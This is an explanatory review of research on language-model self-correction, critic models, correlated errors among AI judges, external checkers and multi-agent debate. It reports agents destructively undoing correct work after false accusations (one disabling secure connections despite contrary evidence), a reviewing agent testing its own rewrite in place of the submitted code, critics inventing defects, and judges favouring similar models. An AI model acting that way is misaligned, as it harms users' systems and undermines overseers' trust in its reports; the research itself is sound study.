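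SAT suits a second look because a solution can be very hard to find but can be checked by going through the conditions one by one. Stav and colleagues tested whether this pattern held across 23 kinds of reasoning question, using two other models to rate how easy each kind was to check. Average gains tended to be larger where checking was easier (a rank correlation of 0.65, where 1 would be a perfect match). Accuracy rose by 16.2 points on zebra puzzles, which involve combining clues to work out who owns what, and fell by 4.3 points on film recommendations.

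Revising can make an answer worse when there is no clear right answer to check it against. In the word game Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to several target words. Claude Haiku replaced its first clue 98.7% of the time, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

The two studies can both be right because they differ in tasks, starting accuracy and what they compare revision with. Tao and colleagues compared revising with answering afresh, while Stav and colleagues compared it only with the first answer. Some of the gains Stav and colleagues found may therefore come from longer reasoning. For some reasoning questions, their first prompt asked for a short answer and the later ones asked for reasoning. Their second SAT prompt also explained how to check each condition, unlike the first. Whether the gains come from checking or from extra reasoning may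 not matter to a user who only wants a better answer, but it does matter when deciding whether to show the model its earlier answer.

Tests on a wider range of models also gave mixed results. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions* found that revising lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 on school arithmetic and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. All five revision prompts tested on the reading questions lowered average accuracy, though the neutral one lowered it least.

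### Corrections that only repair the format

Some apparent corrections do not change the model's answer. Researchers usually grade models with a program that extracts the final answer from the text. If a model reaches its length limit before stating its answer, the program marks the response wrong. If a second response then states the answer the first was working toward, the model seems to have corrected itself.

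In *The Calibration Floor*, Chen, Qu and Wang (2026) separated cases where an answer was unreadable from changes between two readable answers. In tests on two large models, revision appeared to raise accuracy by as much as 27.5 points, but questions where both answers were readable showed no net gain. With smaller models, they kept the reasoning already written and forced the model to state its answer in a readable form. This removed a median of 71% of the gap between the apparent effect of revision and the effect on readable answers. Changing the prompt could also turn an apparent loss into an apparent gain.

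This is a reason to be suspicious of very large improvements from a very low start. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions*, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on school arithmetic rose from 17.4% to 43.0%. The researchers count missing answers as wrong, so part of that rise could come from the model fixing the format of its answers.

### Second looks inside reasoning models

Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and often check a result or try another method along the way, so they can review an answer several times before the user sees it. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, studied this in eight models working on five sets of maths problems. They used another model to find each point where the working reached a possible answer, then checked whether later reasoning changed that answer.

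More than 90% of these second looks left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of the total and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. Confirming an answer is appropriate when it is right, and these models were often right the first time. But they rechecked more on easy problems than on hard ones, where rechecking would have been more useful. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) found a similar pattern in one model, Qwen3-8B, which on easier problems mostly rechecked its results instead of changing its approach.

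Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *FoE*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion by comparing the first solution in a model's working with the later ones. For Qwen3-32B on a 2025 maths competition, the later solutions introduced more errors than they corrected. Of the cases the paper lists, 13.0% went from right to wrong and 7.1% from wrong to right. The list leaves out cases where both solutions were right, so it can't be used to calculate how often a right first solution was followed by a wrong one. These results don't necessarily contradict the small gains that Kang and colleagues found, because a model can explore a wrong alternative and then return to its first answer.

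Newer models also show gains, but the sizes vary widely. In *AhaPro*, Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 400 rebus puzzles, which use pictures and the arrangement of letters to represent a word or phrase. Where the working showed both a first and a final answer, every model's final answers were more accurate on average. Qwen 3.8 Max corrected 22.8% of its wrong first answers and spoiled 5.9% of its right ones, raising its accuracy from 50.0% to 58.4%. Gemini 3.5 Flash corrected about 4% of its wrong answers and spoiled about 4% of its right ones, for a gain of 0.6 points. These cases are not typical of the full set, as Doubao 2.1 Pro got 86% of them right, compared with 41% of all the puzzles.

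Models often failed to fix problems they had identified. Depending on the model, 33% to 67% of cases where a conflict was identified in its working led to no effective revision. Models also dropped better ideas after finding them. Doubao failed to keep 653 of the 1,084 improvements it found to its reasoning.

Language models are often less accurate when they change strategy partway through a problem. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026) analysed more than a million reasoning traces, mostly from a small model. On maths, that model was right in 14% of attempts where it changed strategy and 33% of the others. Among attempts at the same problem, the gap narrowed to about eight percentage points. Even this smaller gap does not prove that changing strategy lowered accuracy, because a model may change strategy when an attempt is already going badly.

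The same researchers then asked the model to reconsider every answer, using a prompt that began "Wait, we need to reconsider." On maths, its accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, as it fixed 50,574 answers and broke 23,500. If it had simply answered again with the same accuracy, it would have fixed and broken about equal numbers. The maths result is evidence that a second look can do more than give the model another try, although format repair could explain some of the gain. On crossword clues the numbers were almost equal, at 5,380 fixed and 5,004 broken.

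### How the first answer gets in the way

A model that sees its earlier answer may repeat the reasoning that led to it. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 models difficult problems, with or without a wrong solution to check first. On ten problems from a 2024 maths competition, the wrong solution cut GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 52% to 18%. GPT-5's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on those problems and by about six points on a set from 2025.

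Telling the models that a draft was wrong did not remove its effect on their new attempts. In a game where players combine four numbers to make 24, the new attempts were still similar in structure to the wrong draft. The main tests measured only the harm from wrong drafts, but Cheng and colleagues also found that correct drafts generally improved performance.

Guo and colleagues tested something similar to blind review on rebus puzzles by removing a model's earlier reasoning. They stopped Qwen 3.8 Max at 44 points where it had noted a conflict but still favoured a wrong answer. With its earlier reasoning in view, it kept the wrong answer 47.7% of the time. Without that reasoning, it kept the wrong answer only 9.1% of the time, but the share of right answers rose only from 11.4% to 15.9%. Starting again also led to more mistakes where the model had been on the right track.

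### What further rounds add

The correction and damage rates also help explain why repeated revision soon stops helping. If both rates stayed the same from round to round, accuracy would settle where the number of answers fixed equals the number broken. Setting (1 − *p*)*d* equal to *ph* gives

*p* = *d*/(*d* + *h*).

With Mistral's rates on SAT, accuracy would go from 35% to 65%, then 78% and 84%, and level off at 89%. With Claude Haiku's rates on the multiple-choice questions, it would level off at 34%, almost where it began. In practice the gains usually fade sooner, because the errors left after the first round tend to be harder to correct.

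Experiments show that the gains from revising level off after the first round or two. Tao and colleagues let models revise up to five times on the maths task and found almost no gain after the first revision. *From Stages to States* (2026), which tests a model designed to revise its own reasoning about images, reports gains of 2.0 to 3.6 points from the first round on one set of questions and at most 4.9 points from any number of rounds. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026), all seven models gained most from their first attempt to repair faulty code and little after the second.

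Cumulative success rates can make extra rounds of revision look safer than they are. *Evaluating Self-Correcting Vision Agents Through Quantitative and Qualitative Metrics* (2026) reports that cumulative success rose from about 62% on the first attempt to 79% by the fifth. This rate still counts a success if a later attempt fails, so it cannot fall. To match it in real use, a system would have to recognise the successful attempt and stop there. When Cheng and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B keep revising its latest answer, whether or not it was right, its accuracy gradually fell.

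An answer that has stopped changing can still be wrong. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) found that when a model repeatedly rewrites a text, the text quickly settles into a form the model favors. A user who takes this stability as a sign of quality could become more confident in a mistake.

### Deciding which revisions to keep

A system doesn't have to accept every revision, but telling the good changes from the bad is difficult. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions, Claude Haiku's revisions would correct about 128 wrong answers and make about 133 right answers wrong. A filter that accepted 80% of the good changes and 20% of the bad ones would produce a net gain of about 75 right answers, instead of a net loss of about 5.

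One approach is to predict from the first answer whether revising will help. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions* trained filters, called gates, to do this using signs such as the model's confidence. The results varied widely:

| Model and task | First answer | Always revise | Use the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, reading questions | 80.8% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 17.4% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
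| Qwen3-Coder-30B, cause and effect | 56.1% | 83.7% | 56.1% |

The gate made a harmful procedure useful for Qwen2.5-7B but blocked a gain of more than 27 points for Qwen3-Coder. The researchers call these results exploratory because they could not confirm for every model that they had kept the test questions separate from those used to build the gate. When Chen and colleagues repeated another published method that relied on the model's confidence, they did not reproduce its reported gain.

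Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, trained one small program to spot answers that are probably wrong and another to choose where in the working to restart. Their system keeps the working up to that point, inserts the message "Resolve this concisely." as if it came from the user, and lets the model continue. Average accuracy across four models and six sets of maths problems rose from 37.1% to 55.3%, without any change to the models. The message worked much better as a new user request than as part of the model's own working.

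The gate was trained on 2,874 answers marked right or wrong, so this is not purely intrinsic self-correction. The gate also flags any attempt that never reaches a final answer. Since the inserted message includes an instruction to be brief, some of the improvement may come from the model finishing within the length limit.

Another approach is to keep a revision only if it scores higher than the old version. *TAME* (2026) applies this to systems that repeatedly rewrite themselves and also describes a version for single answers, such as a software fix scored by its tests. The part of the system that writes revisions sees one set of examples. The system then scores each revision on a separate set and passes back only whether it was accepted. This makes it harder to produce revisions that do well only on the scoring examples.

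*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that a system's true performance can fall even if every update it accepts raises its measured score. For example, a program could pass more of the tests used to decide which updates to accept by memorising the answers, and get worse at everything else. The paper also proves that no checking procedure that always finishes can accept every real improvement and reject all other updates if there are no limits on what it must evaluate. If the test and the number of proposed updates are both limited, a procedure can do this, but only for improvement as measured by that test.

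### Training models to correct themselves

Developers can also train a model to revise well. One way is to show it examples of good corrections, but Kumar and colleagues identified two weaknesses in this approach in 2024, which *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) summarises. The model may learn to fix the errors in the examples but not its own, or it may learn to give a good first answer and then hardly change it. Kumar and colleagues' method, SCoRe, instead uses reinforcement learning. The model makes two successive attempts and receives rewards for good results. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) concludes from this and related work that reinforcement learning is what makes self-correction usable.

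Rewarding only the final answer may not teach a model to correct itself, because the model rarely produces a successful correction to learn from. In *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation* (2026), at most 0.3% of responses after standard training contained a wrong answer that the model then corrected. The paper proposes building training examples from pairs of attempts to make corrections more common. A model also needs to reason well enough in the first place. Reinforcement learning alone did not teach models that reasoned poorly in Korean to correct their mistakes in that language.

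*REIN* (2026) reports a more successful result. Its trained model corrected 82 of 747 wrong drafts (11.0%) and spoiled 22 of 2,454 right ones. The correction rate was about 12 times the damage rate, and a ratio of 3.3 would have kept accuracy the same. Because three-quarters of the drafts were already right, accuracy rose by only 1.9 points. The model could also decline to answer, and mostly did so when its draft was wrong or unreliable.

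A model can learn to correct itself more often without getting better at it. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) trained a model on examples that began off topic, admitted the mistake and then answered properly. The researchers then pushed the model off topic by altering its internal signals. The more of these examples it had seen, the more often it tried again, but its attempts were no more likely to improve the answer. The interference continued during these attempts, which may have limited how much the model could recover.

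Training on revision can also improve the first answer. *MM-ReCoder* (2026) trained a model to write code that reproduces a chart and then to improve that code. The model's first attempts improved even during a training stage that rewarded only the second attempt. Kang and colleagues trained two models on worked solutions with different amounts of rechecking, keeping the total length of the training text the same. The versions trained on the most rechecking were about four points more accurate than those trained on the least. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of that gain, and later corrections for 0.3.

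## Does a separate critic or a checking tool do better than the author?

The simplest separate critic is the same model, shown the work as if somebody else had written it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested how much difference this makes by putting the same wrong answer to a question either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continued. Because the question and the error were identical, a model that corrected the user's mistake but not its own must have had the knowledge to correct both.

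Tsui calls the gap the self-correction blind spot and defines it as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's reply) / (accuracy when the error is in the user's message).

One version of Llama 3.1 8B reached the right answer to 55.6% of school maths problems when the error came from the user, and 36.3% when it was in the model's own reply. This relative drop, called the blind spot, was about 35% (1 − 36.3/55.6). The average blind spot across 14 models was 64.5%.

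Reasoning models, which were not among the 14, had little or no blind spot. Tsui traces the difference to training examples. The usual ones contain almost no phrases such as "Wait" or "Hold on", while those written by reasoning models often contain dozens. Adding "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89.3%. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning with corrections cut it by 76%.

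The 64.5% comes from errors that Tsui planted. When Tsui showed models errors they had really made, presented as a user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Some of those catches could come from having another try. The test also contains no right answers, so it can't measure how often models change right answers to wrong ones.

### A fresh session

Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tried a similar separation on longer work. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 programs, technical documents and presentation scripts, and Song planted five errors in each. The same model then reviewed them under four conditions:

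| Review | Planted errors found | Findings that matched a planted error | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, work only | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Original session, first review | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session, with the original request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Original session, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

The only clear difference is that the fresh session that saw just the work did better than the second review in the original session. Song first reported that the fresh session beat all the alternatives, then withdrew that claim. Most of the advantage had come from one of three runs, and Song dropped another run after failing to confirm that its records were unedited model output.

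A difference in language complicates even the remaining result. The work was in Korean, and the model reviewed it in Korean in the original session but in English in a fresh one. Using English may have helped the fresh reviews, or it may have hurt their scores, because the scoring program compared their findings with Korean descriptions of the errors. The low match rates may also understate how well all four reviews did, since the model could have found real errors that Song had not planted. A fresh session takes little effort to start and seems a better place for a second look, but this experiment doesn't show that it beats a single review by the author.

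### Different models, similar mistakes

A model from another company may repeat the first model's mistakes, because different models often choose the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this on two large sets of multiple-choice results. Among 71 models on one set, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on the other set, the figures were 42% and 13%.

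Random picking is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Tempting answers can also mislead both the author and the critic, which makes errors harder for review to catch. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

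A critic is too lenient on a model that makes the same mistakes it does. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) asked nine models to mark other models' answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. But the Llama model had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions, with 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%. All nine judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy.

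A standard formula from survey statistics shows how quickly similarity reduces the value of extra reviewers. Suppose that the errors of *n* reviewers all have the same variance *σ*², and that every pair has correlation *ρ*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The variance of their average is then *σ*²[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]/*n*. An average of *m* independent reviewers would have variance *σ*²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives

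*m* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

Five reviewers with a correlation of 0.6 are worth 5/3.4, or about 1.5 independent ones. However many more join, the total never passes 1/*ρ*:

| Correlation | 3 reviewers | 5 reviewers | 9 reviewers | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

The formula is exact for averages but only a rough guide for yes-or-no verdicts. For a single reviewer, the effect of correlated errors can be calculated directly. In the earlier example, a first decision-maker and a reviewer are each right on 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases. Both are wrong on 10 cases if their errors are unrelated, and on 64 if their errors have a correlation of 0.6. With that correlation, the reviewer disagrees with only 36 of the first decision-maker's 100 errors, and 6.9% of the verdicts they agree on are wrong,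 compared with 1.2% when their errors are unrelated.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models had to say whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine worth about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. The most similar pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

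Kohli's study treated the answer that most of 100 people chose as correct, but people often disagree about such sentences, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings. Even on the items where at least 80% of people agreed, however, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones.

Whether the critic is stronger than the author seems to matter more than whether it is a different model. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, planted errors in good answers and had models revise them with and without a hint from a simulated user. They then picked out the cases where only the revision with the hint had fixed the error, and asked a judge which revision was better. When the small model Qwen3-8B judged its own revisions, it chose the corrected one 68% of the time, and the much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro chose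 it 81% of the time. For revisions by Gemini 3 Flash, which is closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro in ability, self-judging and outside judging were equally poor, at 54% and 55%. (Calling the two revisions a tie counted as a mistake.)

### Checking against something outside the model

Song's own manuscript shows the limit of rereading. A review in a fresh session found 15 errors in a draft. Another review, focused on the references, then found wrong or invented author names in seven of the 15 references. To catch such errors, reviewers have to look up who wrote each cited paper unless they already know.

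External feedback can give a model information that it can't get by rereading its own answer. Running a test shows what a program does, which a model reading the code can only predict. A retrieved document can contain a fact that the model never learned, and a user knows what they wanted and what happened when they tried the answer. A proof checker is a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules. It doesn't share the model's blind spots, and a persuasive explanation can't change its result. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) concluded that self-correction works on tasks where reliable external feedback is available.

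A reliable checker also prevents a model from replacing right answers with wrong ones. Suppose a model writes a proof, the checker identifies the step that fails, and the model tries again until the proof passes. The system stops at the first valid proof, so it never revises a right answer.

A checking tool helps only if it tests the right thing. A proof checker certifies only the statement it receives, so someone still has to make sure that the statement means what the author intended. Sometimes the tests don't even run. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, examined a published set of 533 pairs of correct and faulty programs. The accompanying code defined tests but never ran them, so it passed every program that loaded, including 252 of the faulty ones. Once Farrag made the tests run, none of the faulty programs passed, nor did 26 of the programs labelled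 correct.

### Acting on accurate feedback

Even accurate feedback helps only if the model can act on it. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (September 2026), Jiang, Liu and colleagues gave 19 models writing tasks that a program could check exactly, such as producing a text of a set length that includes certain words. After each draft, the program listed every remaining error, for instance that the text was 12 words too long, and the model could revise up to eight times.

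Average success ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Larger models did not always do better. Llama 3.1 8B and GLM-4 9B are similar in size, but when they revised the same drafts to an exact length, Llama succeeded 85% of the time and GLM 8%.

Between 79% and 90% of failed runs, depending on the type of task, repeated an earlier draft word for word. When Llama or GLM was repeating itself, Jiang and colleagues deleted the earlier conversation, keeping only the task, the latest draft and the checker's report. This raised the chance of a new draft on the next attempt by more than 40 percentage points for both models, but raised final success by only 11 points for Llama and five for GLM. As in Song's experiment, a fresh start helped a little, but most of the new drafts were still wrong.

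### What users can add

Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested how much a user's objection adds to a model's own attempt at improvement. In their main experiment, they took 500 difficult requests, mostly about programming, maths and logic, and made four faulty versions of a good answer to each. One version, for example, told the reader to delete every user from a database instead of only the inactive ones. Asked to improve the answer without a hint, Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86.3% of the errors. Its success depended on how much the simulated user told it:

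| What the user said | Errors fixed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.3% |
| That something was wrong | 89.7% |
| What was wrong | 92.8% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% |

Qwen3-8B gained much more from full feedback, rising from 42.7% to 77.9%. An objection is therefore most useful when it is specific and the model could not have found the problem alone.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also used feedback that people had given in real conversations. The share of complaints that the models resolved rose from 70% to 89% for Gemini and from 26% to 53% for Qwen. These figures are less reliable than those for the planted errors. In both cases another model judged the results, but its judgments closely matched a human annotator's on the planted errors and were only slightly better than chance at matching them on the real complaints.

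A model that compares the revisions may also reject corrections that depended on the user's feedback. In some of the real conversations, Gemini 3 Flash resolved the complaint only when it had that feedback. Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred the revision that resolved the complaint in only 34% of these cases, and tended to reward better style over a correction it could not recognise. A company that lets a model approve changes that users request could end up rejecting the most valuable ones.

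### Reviewers that find faults in correct work

The planted-error experiments give the reviewer an error to find. Most work that reaches a reviewer may be fine, and telling the reviewer to look for faults can then do harm. A request to explain what is wrong and fix it implies that something is wrong. To comply, a model may object to a matter of taste or invent a requirement. Farrag gives this tendency to accept a request's premise as one possible reason models edit correct code, and cites earlier work on critic models which found that longer critiques can include more invented defects.

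Farrag's November 2026 study repeats an experiment in which Jin and Chen found that models rejected many more correct programs when asked to explain and fix faults than when asked only for a verdict. Farrag gave six newer models 424 short programs labelled correct and 612 labelled faulty. The models wrongly rejected 10.6% of the correct programs when asked only for a verdict, and 16.0% when they also had to explain and fix any fault. They missed only about 1% of the faulty programs either way.

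Many of the apparent false alarms were justified. Farrag checked the programs the models rejected and found that 79 of those labeled correct failed on valid inputs. Correcting the labels lowered the false rejection rates to 3.7% and 5.9%. Asking for a fix still caused extra false alarms, but far fewer than in Jin and Chen's results, where the average rate rose from 41.9% to 60.7%. Newer models probably explain some of the difference, although the settings also changed.

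A false alarm damages a program only if somebody applies the proposed fix. On programs that were still correct after Farrag's checks, 28.9% of the proposed fixes failed the tests or did not run. On faulty programs, 93.1% of the fixes passed. A team that applied every fix without testing it would repair about 92% of its faulty programs and break about 1.7% of its correct ones. The repair rate *d* is roughly 54 times the breakage rate *h*, so the review would reduce errors as long as fewer than about 98% of the programs were already correct. The result is strong, but it applies to short, self-contained programs, most of them with obvious planted faults.

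When a review rejects a program and proposes a fix, teams can do better by testing the fix before they accept it. One filter runs the original program and the fix on the same inputs. It reverses the rejection if the two behave identically, or if the fix fails where the original works. In Farrag's tests, the filter reversed 62 of 195 rejections of Python programs labelled correct, while the share of faulty programs accepted rose from 0.8% to 1.2%.

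A tool is not enough if the reviewer uses it to test the wrong thing. Farrag let a coding agent run programs during its review, and the agent rejected 18% of the correct programs, more than the average for the six models without tools on the same problems. In 168 of the 171 reviews where it used commands, the agent replaced the submitted program with its own rewrite and ran only the rewrite, so its tests could not show that the submitted program was broken.

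### False accusations

The danger is greater when an AI agent can change a live system and is told that its work is at fault. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studied this in 365 tasks. Each began with work that a check had confirmed was correct. The agent was then wrongly told, in a message, a file or the project's instructions, that this work had caused a later problem. It could find evidence supporting its work, but the facts needed to settle the matter were on a system it couldn't reach. The safe response was to leave the work alone and ask for those facts.

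All 14 models damaged correct work in a substantial share of runs:

| Model | Runs in which it damaged correct work |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 19.7% |
| Grok 4.5 | 27.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48.2% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 60.1% |

In one task, a manager blamed a website's security certificate settings for an error. GPT-5.6 Sol found that no replacement certificate existed and that removing the settings would disable secure connections, but it removed them anyway. Three other models with the same evidence kept the settings and asked the certificate provider to check.

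Weaker models usually accepted the blame and made the change. Stronger models more often found the evidence in their favour but overrode it. On average, the models overrode the evidence slightly more often for work they had finished and checked themselves in the same session than for work they had inherited with saved records.

These damage rates come from cases where every accusation was false, so they don't show that agents should ignore complaints. Whether complaints lead to more repairs than damage depends on how often the accuser is right, as with the expert notes that Brown and colleagues showed to AI judges. Even when repairs are more common, the harm from one disabled website may outweigh the benefit of several small fixes.

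Mao and colleagues tested three safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax M3. Without safeguards, the two models together damaged correct work in 41.9% of runs. A written rule requiring the agent to produce new, checkable evidence before undoing verified work cut the rate to 13.2%. Blocking destructive actions until the agent cited such evidence or a user confirmed the change cut it to 11.9%. Applying the block only when the agent seemed to be accepting blame or ignoring evidence cut it to 10.8%. The tests did not include justified complaints, so it is unknown how many real repairs the safeguards would prevent.

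## Does discussion among models beat a simple vote?

In multi-agent debate, several models, or several copies of one model, answer the same question and review each other's answers. They don't usually argue assigned sides before a judge. A typical debate has four steps:

1. Each agent (one running copy of a model) answers the question independently.
2. Each agent receives the others' answers and reasoning, along with its own.
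3. Each agent keeps or revises its answer. Steps 2 and 3 make up one round, and a debate can have several rounds.
4. The system counts the agents' final answers, and the most common one wins.

A system could skip the discussion and count the agents' first answers. Voting alone can improve accuracy, especially when wrong answers differ from one another. If two of five agents correctly get 412 for a sum and the others get 402, 421 and 512, the right answer wins even though most of the agents were wrong. To measure what discussion adds, researchers need to compare the final vote with a vote on the first answers, because a comparison with a single agent mixes the effect of discussion with the effect of voting.

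### Five copies of a small model

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, made this comparison with five copies of a small open model. They used seven sets of questions, on subjects such as arithmetic, medicine, formal logic and common sense. These are the average accuracies when every agent saw every answer:

| Model | One agent | Vote without discussion | Vote after two rounds | Vote after five rounds |
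|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.6% |

For Qwen, having several answers added 4.9 percentage points. Two rounds of discussion removed 3.1 of those points, and after five rounds the group did worse than a single agent. The vote without discussion also needed fewer answers, five per question compared with 15 for a two-round debate.

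With Qwen, debate did worse than the simple vote after two rounds because of the arithmetic questions, where the vote was right 99% of the time and debate 76%. On the other six sets, the vote averaged 73.2% and debate 73.4%. Llama's losses were more widespread, with the vote ahead on five of the seven sets.

The results were similar for stronger models. Qwen2.5-32B scored 94.3% on school maths by voting and 94.0% after two rounds of debate. Three GPT-4 agents averaged 83.4% on four test sets by voting and 82.8% after three rounds of discussion.

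Choi and colleagues also tested mixed groups, but every member was a copy of Qwen2.5-7B told to act as, for example, a doctor, a programmer or a mathematician. Voting beat debate on school maths, 93.7% to 80.3% after two rounds, but debate beat voting on medical questions, 84.2% to 82.4%. Groups of different models might behave differently, because different models are less likely to make the same errors than copies of one model in different roles.

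Earlier researchers may have found larger benefits from debate partly because of how they graded answers. When Choi and colleagues used an older program to extract the final answers on school maths, debate scored 75.3% and the vote scored 67.0%. When they told the agents to write the answer in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7% and the vote scored 94.0%.

### Why the average belief may not change

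*Debate or Vote* also offers a mathematical explanation. In its model, an agent gives each possible answer a weight, and its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. The agent picks an answer at random, with each answer's probability equal to the agent's belief in it. After each round, the agent adds one to an answer's weight for every agent that chose that answer, including itself.

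Suppose that five agents each give the right answer a weight of 6 and the wrong answer a weight of 4. Each agent has a 60% chance of choosing the right answer, so on average the five split 3 to 2. If each agent adds those votes to its weights, they become 9 and 6, and its belief in the right answer is still 60%. If four agents choose the right answer, the belief rises to 67%, and if only two do, it falls to 53%. Averaged over all possible splits, it stays at 60%.

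In general, if the belief is *p*, the weights add up to *S* and the agent sees *n* answers, the expected new belief is

(*pS* + *np*)/(*S* + *n*) = *p*.

Mathematicians call a process like this a martingale, meaning that its expected next value always equals its current one. Some debates move models towards the truth and others move them away from it, but the average change is zero.

The total weight does change, from 10 to 15. The five answers came from beliefs the agents already held, so they contain no new evidence, but each agent counts them as if they did, which is a form of entrenchment. Suppose the answer with 60% of the weight is wrong, and a test adds five counts for the right one. If the test came before any discussion, the right answer would lead 9 to 6. After four rounds with the average split, the weights would be 18 and 12, and the wrong answer would still lead 18 to 17 after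 the test.

Discussion can also erase the advantage of voting. If five independent agents are each right 60% of the time, a majority of them is right 68% of the time. If they talk until they all agree, but each is still right only 60% of the time, the final vote is also right only 60% of the time. If they all join the initial majority instead, each agent's accuracy rises to 68%, which only matches a vote taken at the start.

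The theorem depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that agents count every answer equally, whatever the reasons behind it, and learn nothing else between rounds. It also assumes that each agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it sees, which holds if they all start with the same beliefs and see every answer. A real model also reads the arguments and may notice a mistake in one of them, which it could not do by only counting answers.

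The experiments only partly fit the theorem. Across five rounds, the average accuracy of individual Qwen agents stayed almost flat on most test sets, but on formal logic it fell from 49.4% to 40.5%. On arithmetic, agents working alone scored 81.4%, but average accuracy was already down to 54.0% in the first round listed. The first exchange seems to have caused most of this drop, before accuracy levelled off.

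### Confidence and varied starting answers

Discussion can improve beliefs on average if right answers carry more weight than wrong ones. Choi and colleagues showed how much this could help by locking each agent's answer as soon as it was right. After five rounds, Qwen's average score reached 82.9%. This method requires knowing the right answer, so its score is an upper limit unless a reliable checker is available. In a practical version, agents kept any answer that matched the majority. This version scored 76.3% after two rounds, slightly below the simple vote.

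Having agents state how confident they are can give right answers more weight. If three agents give a wrong answer with confidence 4 out of 10 and two give the right one with confidence 8, the right answer wins 16 to 12. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, prove that the expected belief in the right answer rises under this weighting, provided that more confident answers are more likely to be right. Language models are often confident when wrong, so the researchers trained theirs to report confidence accurately and to use other agents' confidence when revising their answers.

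They also tried starting the debate with more varied answers, by sampling ten and picking five that include as many different ones as possible. For Qwen, this raised the share of questions with at least one correct starting answer from 79% to 91%. The proof requires that more distinct answers never lower the chance of success. Varied answers improve the debate's starting point, but they do not create a drift towards the truth once it begins.

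Choosing for variety can also reduce the right answer's share. If seven of the ten answers are right and the other three all differ from one another, only two of the five chosen are right. The share falls from 70% to 40%, so the agents have to recognise the right answer by its reasoning.

The average gains over a simple vote, across six sets of questions, were modest:

| Type of debate | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
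|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −4.0 points | −1.7 points |
| Varied starting answers | +0.7 | +1.1 |
| Trained confidence signals | +1.3 | +2.5 |
| Both | +1.7 | +2.4 |

The vote in this comparison appears to come from the untrained models, so some of the gain attributed to confidence signals could come from training that made the agents better at answering, with or without discussion.

### Training models to debate

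*Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing debate with a vote among the same trained agents. It extends the martingale model by letting each agent add weight to the possible answers based on its own critique of the arguments. An agent's expected belief in the right answer rises if the critique gives that answer a larger share of its weight than the agent's current belief does.

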